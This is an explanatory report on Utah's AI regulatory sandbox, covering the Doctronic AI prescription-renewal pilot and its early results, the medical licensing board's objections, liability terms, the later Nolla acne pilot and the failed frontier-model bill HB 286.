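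Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah gave the state's AI office much clearer credit in April 2026. President Trump had asked Congress in March to replace most state AI laws with a light national standard, but the plan lacked the votes. Kennedy suggested breaking the deadlock with a federal version of Utah's policy laboratory, which would give companies regulatory certainty and recommend consumer protections. He hoped the administration would "lift the template that already is working", KSL reported.

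The idea came from a meeting on April 2 between Utah's members of Congress and state leaders, including Cox and Cullimore. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, thought a federal version could be a compromise between the administration and defenders of state laws. Koopman said nobody had yet begun drafting the wider federal framework. Kennedy's proposal is strong evidence that Utah's politicians want the model used outside the state, but weaker evidence that anyone else in Congress wants to adopt it.

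### Whether the objections to a federal sandbox apply to Utah

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, warned that the SANDBOX Act would allow the suspension of any federal rule that AI companies identified as an obstacle. In September 2026, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner called the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in the center's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. *Letter Opposing S.2750 (Cruz)*, from the consumer advocates at NCLC, criticizes the bill's plan to let companies experiment under waivers of federal law for up to a decade.

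Relief could include relaxing the rule that lenders must explain why they have refused someone credit, which Lawfare reported the Chamber of Commerce wanted because some AI models are hard to interpret. Lawfare also observed that many of Cruz's arguments for the bill, such as competition with China, would justify deregulating AI in general. They are not specific reasons for a temporary experiment.

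The objection to companies choosing which rules to challenge also applies to Utah, where companies propose the relief they want and the statute does not limit them to a list of minor rules. Utah's main safeguard is that the responsible regulator must also sign. But under the federal bill, the White House office would have "a great deal of latitude" to ease rules, according to FindLaw.

The concerns about scale and duration apply much less to Utah. The state cannot waive the federal rule on credit refusals or any other federal protection, and its agreements now end after three years at most.

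The Utah Legislature's 2026 amendments nevertheless moved the program somewhat closer to what the critics fear. ALEC's model act still requires harm to be reported immediately, so a state that copied it today would adopt a safeguard that Utah has dropped from its statute.

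## How outside analysts judge the model, and what the medical pilots show

Most of the outside argument about Utah's program concerns its agreement with Doctronic, which lets the company's AI system renew prescriptions. ElizaChat's earlier agreement only gave it time to correct mistakes. Dentacor, a later participant, helps diagnose certain dental conditions, according to the National Law Review. Doctronic's software went further than either by doing on its own something that Utah otherwise reserves for licensed professionals.

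### The Doctronic agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, which treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list excludes controlled substances. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, and the AI may not start a new treatment or change an existing one. Although the title still includes the word "draft", Doctronic, the office and the Division of Professional Licensing signed the contract in October 2025. Its 12-month term began at signature, so more than two months of it had passed when the service opened in January 2026.

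A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software compares the photo with Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to a pharmacy. Otherwise it goes to one of Doctronic's doctors. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

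Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a 10% sample, but the contract requires review of every case.)

The original threshold of 250 filled prescriptions covered all the drugs together. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 for each group of medications before physicians stop checking that group in advance, and the office must approve ending those checks.

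Even 250 cases are too few to reveal rare harms. If renewals seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 78% chance of seeing no such harm among the first 250 patients.

### What the first results show

Busse told KSL in early 2026 that the AI would probably be more thorough than a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic's cofounder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, has made a similar argument. Utah officials said a company analysis of 500 urgent care cases helped persuade them to approve the pilot. In that analysis, the AI's treatment plan matched the physician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%.

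*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that company scientists wrote the study and that nobody outside the company had reviewed it. The study also tested urgent care, where a doctor works out what is wrong with a patient, whereas a doctor renewing a prescription has to judge whether an old treatment is still right. The study therefore does little to support Busse's claim.

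Better evidence came in May 2026, when the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They wanted more information on the rest, so a second physician reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians approved the renewal 97% of the time.

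The AI sent the other 28% of cases to a doctor without recommending renewal. Physicians thought this was right in 69% of those cases and too cautious in 31%. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and cited the 97% figure.

The 91% figure is more informative because a second physician looked only at cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. For every 1,000 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician would have wanted more information on about 90, and neither physician would have approved about 30 of those. Physicians can stop those 30 while they check each renewal in advance, but in the later phases the renewals would go to the pharmacy before any physician review.

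The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. They judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so agreement rates cannot show errors caused by missing information. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, for example, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. According to its public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the disagreements between the AI and clinicians carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found ways a user might deliberately fool the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

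The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Supporters of the pilot often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicine as prescribed. But Doctronic's other cofounder, Matt Pavelle, attributes only about 30% of that problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. That share includes patients who cannot afford the drugs, and faster renewals would not help them much.

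### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

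The state refused the next day. Boyd and the head of the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also suggested the members had sidestepped the state's open meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

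That answered the immediate safety concern but not the complaint about being left out. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic promised to share performance results with the board and said the board could "learn from the experience". The proposal gave the board no say before launch.

The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone he often sees patients whose condition has changed within six months. His main example was blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The American Medical Association also objected to treating renewals as routine. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe and effective.

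Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes bills to license medical AI, attributes such opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have a financial interest in who may prescribe, but the office soon accepted several of their clinical points, which suggests that their objections were not only about money.

### What the office conceded

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, while a full record can also show lab results, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a doctor's decision to stop a drug.

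In the office's view, ordinary care often falls short of that standard too. Emergency doctors regularly prescribe without a full record, and Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The memo acknowledged that this comparison is limited because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a full record matters most for long-term conditions.

The office considered whether to require a health record or a free video appointment, recommend them, or change nothing. It chose to recommend them, with Doctronic recording the reason whenever a patient declined. Its main concern was access, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

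The office also argued that a full record would add little safety because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine lab monitoring. Its own examples weaken that argument, since the memo says kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins, and Doctronic may renew both. The office also proposed that patients on any of three blood-clot drugs have current lab results on file, answer screening questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician after about 90 days.

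The office has since removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches). Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, also lists better use of health records and outside validation of Doctronic's data among the changes.

These corrections support Busse's view that the state can learn by supervising a product closely. They also support the board's complaint, because practicing physicians could have pointed out several of the problems before the launch.

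### Who answers for a mistake

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the board's request for suspension. It warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the AI recommends. In Doctronic's case, that would inflate the 91% agreement rate. But the reviewers did not approve everything, and they also told the company when its AI was too cautious.

Public Citizen was also concerned about accountability. It cited *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), in which the Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello raises the concern that AI companies use contracts to protect themselves while patients struggle to get the records that would show what happened.

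Doctronic's terms of service gave grounds for this concern. They stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Yet the company had bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covered the AI. The office's May memo proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions.

The office now tells the public that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription, that companies must carry insurance or insure themselves, and that patients can still sue. It also says the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The Doctronic agreement doesn't support that last claim, because in it the licensing division promises not to discipline a provider who relied on the AI, if the provider was only the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient.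 An injured patient could still sue that physician.

The agreement also exempts the AI from a state telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and give patients access to them. Doctronic promised to log every decision for review, but this helps regulators more than it helps a patient who wants to know what went wrong.

Another unsettled question is whether the federal Food and Drug Administration should regulate the software as a medical device. Utah's approval does not answer it, because the state can waive only its own rules. Doctronic considers its AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission. The agency said it had not authorized any AI chatbot, and it has indicated it will take a hands-off approach.

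### The October 2026 pilots

In October 2026, Utah added three medical pilots, covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes furthest beyond Doctronic's, because its AI diagnoses patients and issues new prescriptions. The AI may treat only mild acne, using a short list of creams and other topical medicines.

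*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is issued, and reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Nolla can therefore stop advance review sooner than Doctronic, although the office says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than renewing one. The lower risk of the acne medicines may justify this, but 100 patients would reveal even less about rare reactions.

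The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), corrects some weaknesses in the Doctronic contract. Its 12-month period starts when the product becomes available. Nolla's terms may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI, and Nolla must send them to the office before launch. Auditors vetted by the office can examine patient data with identifying details removed.

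Nolla's newer contract is looser on advertising than Doctronic's. Doctronic may not use patient data for advertising. Nolla may not sell its users' data, but it may advertise specific products to them if it labels the ads and discloses any business ties. A company that diagnoses a person's skin problem and also advertises products to that person has a conflict of interest.

Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots. The evaluators will also vet future proposals. The office also presents medical proposals to a working group of the medical board before approving them, and has put Mello on its healthcare advisory group. These steps largely answer the board's complaint about consultation. Meeting the American College of Physicians' demand will require published,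 independent results on how patients fare.

### Favoritism, scale and performance standards

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) makes the most developed case for the program. The think tank praises Utah's legislature for giving a new agency broad power to waive rules. When each exemption needs its own bill, established interest groups can lobby against it, but they have less influence over an agency.

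The dispute with the medical board shows the drawback of that arrangement. In bypassing a profession with an interest in keeping control of prescriptions, Utah also bypassed people who knew which drugs were dangerous. The foundation called Doctronic's list "low-risk" in March. Two months later, the office proposed removing one drug and adding safeguards for several others.

The foundation also worries that an office that makes agreements with individual companies may favor some over others, and that the paperwork for each agreement makes the system hard to expand. Expansion is already proving difficult. In its slides, the office asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, far more than it has approved.

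The department told the medical board in April that it does not promote any private company. Publishing the agreements helps guard against favoritism, since competitors can see what terms others received. But Busse's prediction about Doctronic's thoroughness was awkward because she heads the department supervising the test.

The foundation would eventually replace company-by-company waivers with performance standards, so that any product that met them could qualify. This would reduce both problems, but the foundation acknowledges that choosing the standards is difficult. For example, if the standard were 95% agreement with physicians, Doctronic would pass on the 97% figure and fail on the 91% figure, and neither figure measures whether patients stayed healthy.

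The law firm Manatt notes that relief programs like Utah's test products in the real world. In its letter to the medical board, the state called its program a "controlled environment". Utah controls which drugs are eligible and how closely physicians check the AI, but the program involves real patients and prescriptions.

Analysts who compare state laws tend to be less critical. MultiState and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, both describe Utah as a moderate, light-touch regulator. That description fits its rules for consumer products, but Utah has no comparable rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

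### House Bill 286 and frontier models

A mitigation agreement can only relax a rule that already exists. Utah has no rule on how frontier developers must manage the dangers of their models, so those companies have nothing to ask the office to waive.

Representative Doug Fiefia's House Bill 286, which failed in 2026, would have created such a rule. It would have required safety and child protection plans, protected whistleblowers, and set penalties for violations. The White House memo against the bill called it "unfixable", which left little room to negotiate over the wording.

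Utah's legislators were willing to regulate technology companies in other ways. In the same year, they passed another of Fiefia's bills, the Digital Choice Act, which lets social media users take their data to a competing service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the act among the laws it has supported.

At a hearing in September 2026, Boyd suggested whistleblower protection and reports on models' capabilities to lawmakers. These suggestions overlapped with Fiefia's failed bill. KSL covered the hearing under a headline about extinction risks. The suggestions were much more modest than a plan to prevent extinction, but they went beyond the office's usual work on consumer products.

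The same week, Cox requested a federal law on safety reports and whistleblowers. It would cover every frontier developer, including those with no presence in Utah, and would avoid another fight over whether a state may act alone. But it would need support in Washington, where the White House had just helped defeat similar requirements in a single state.

Utah's legislators could take up Fiefia's proposal again in their 2027 session, when they must also decide whether to renew the act that created Busse's AI office.
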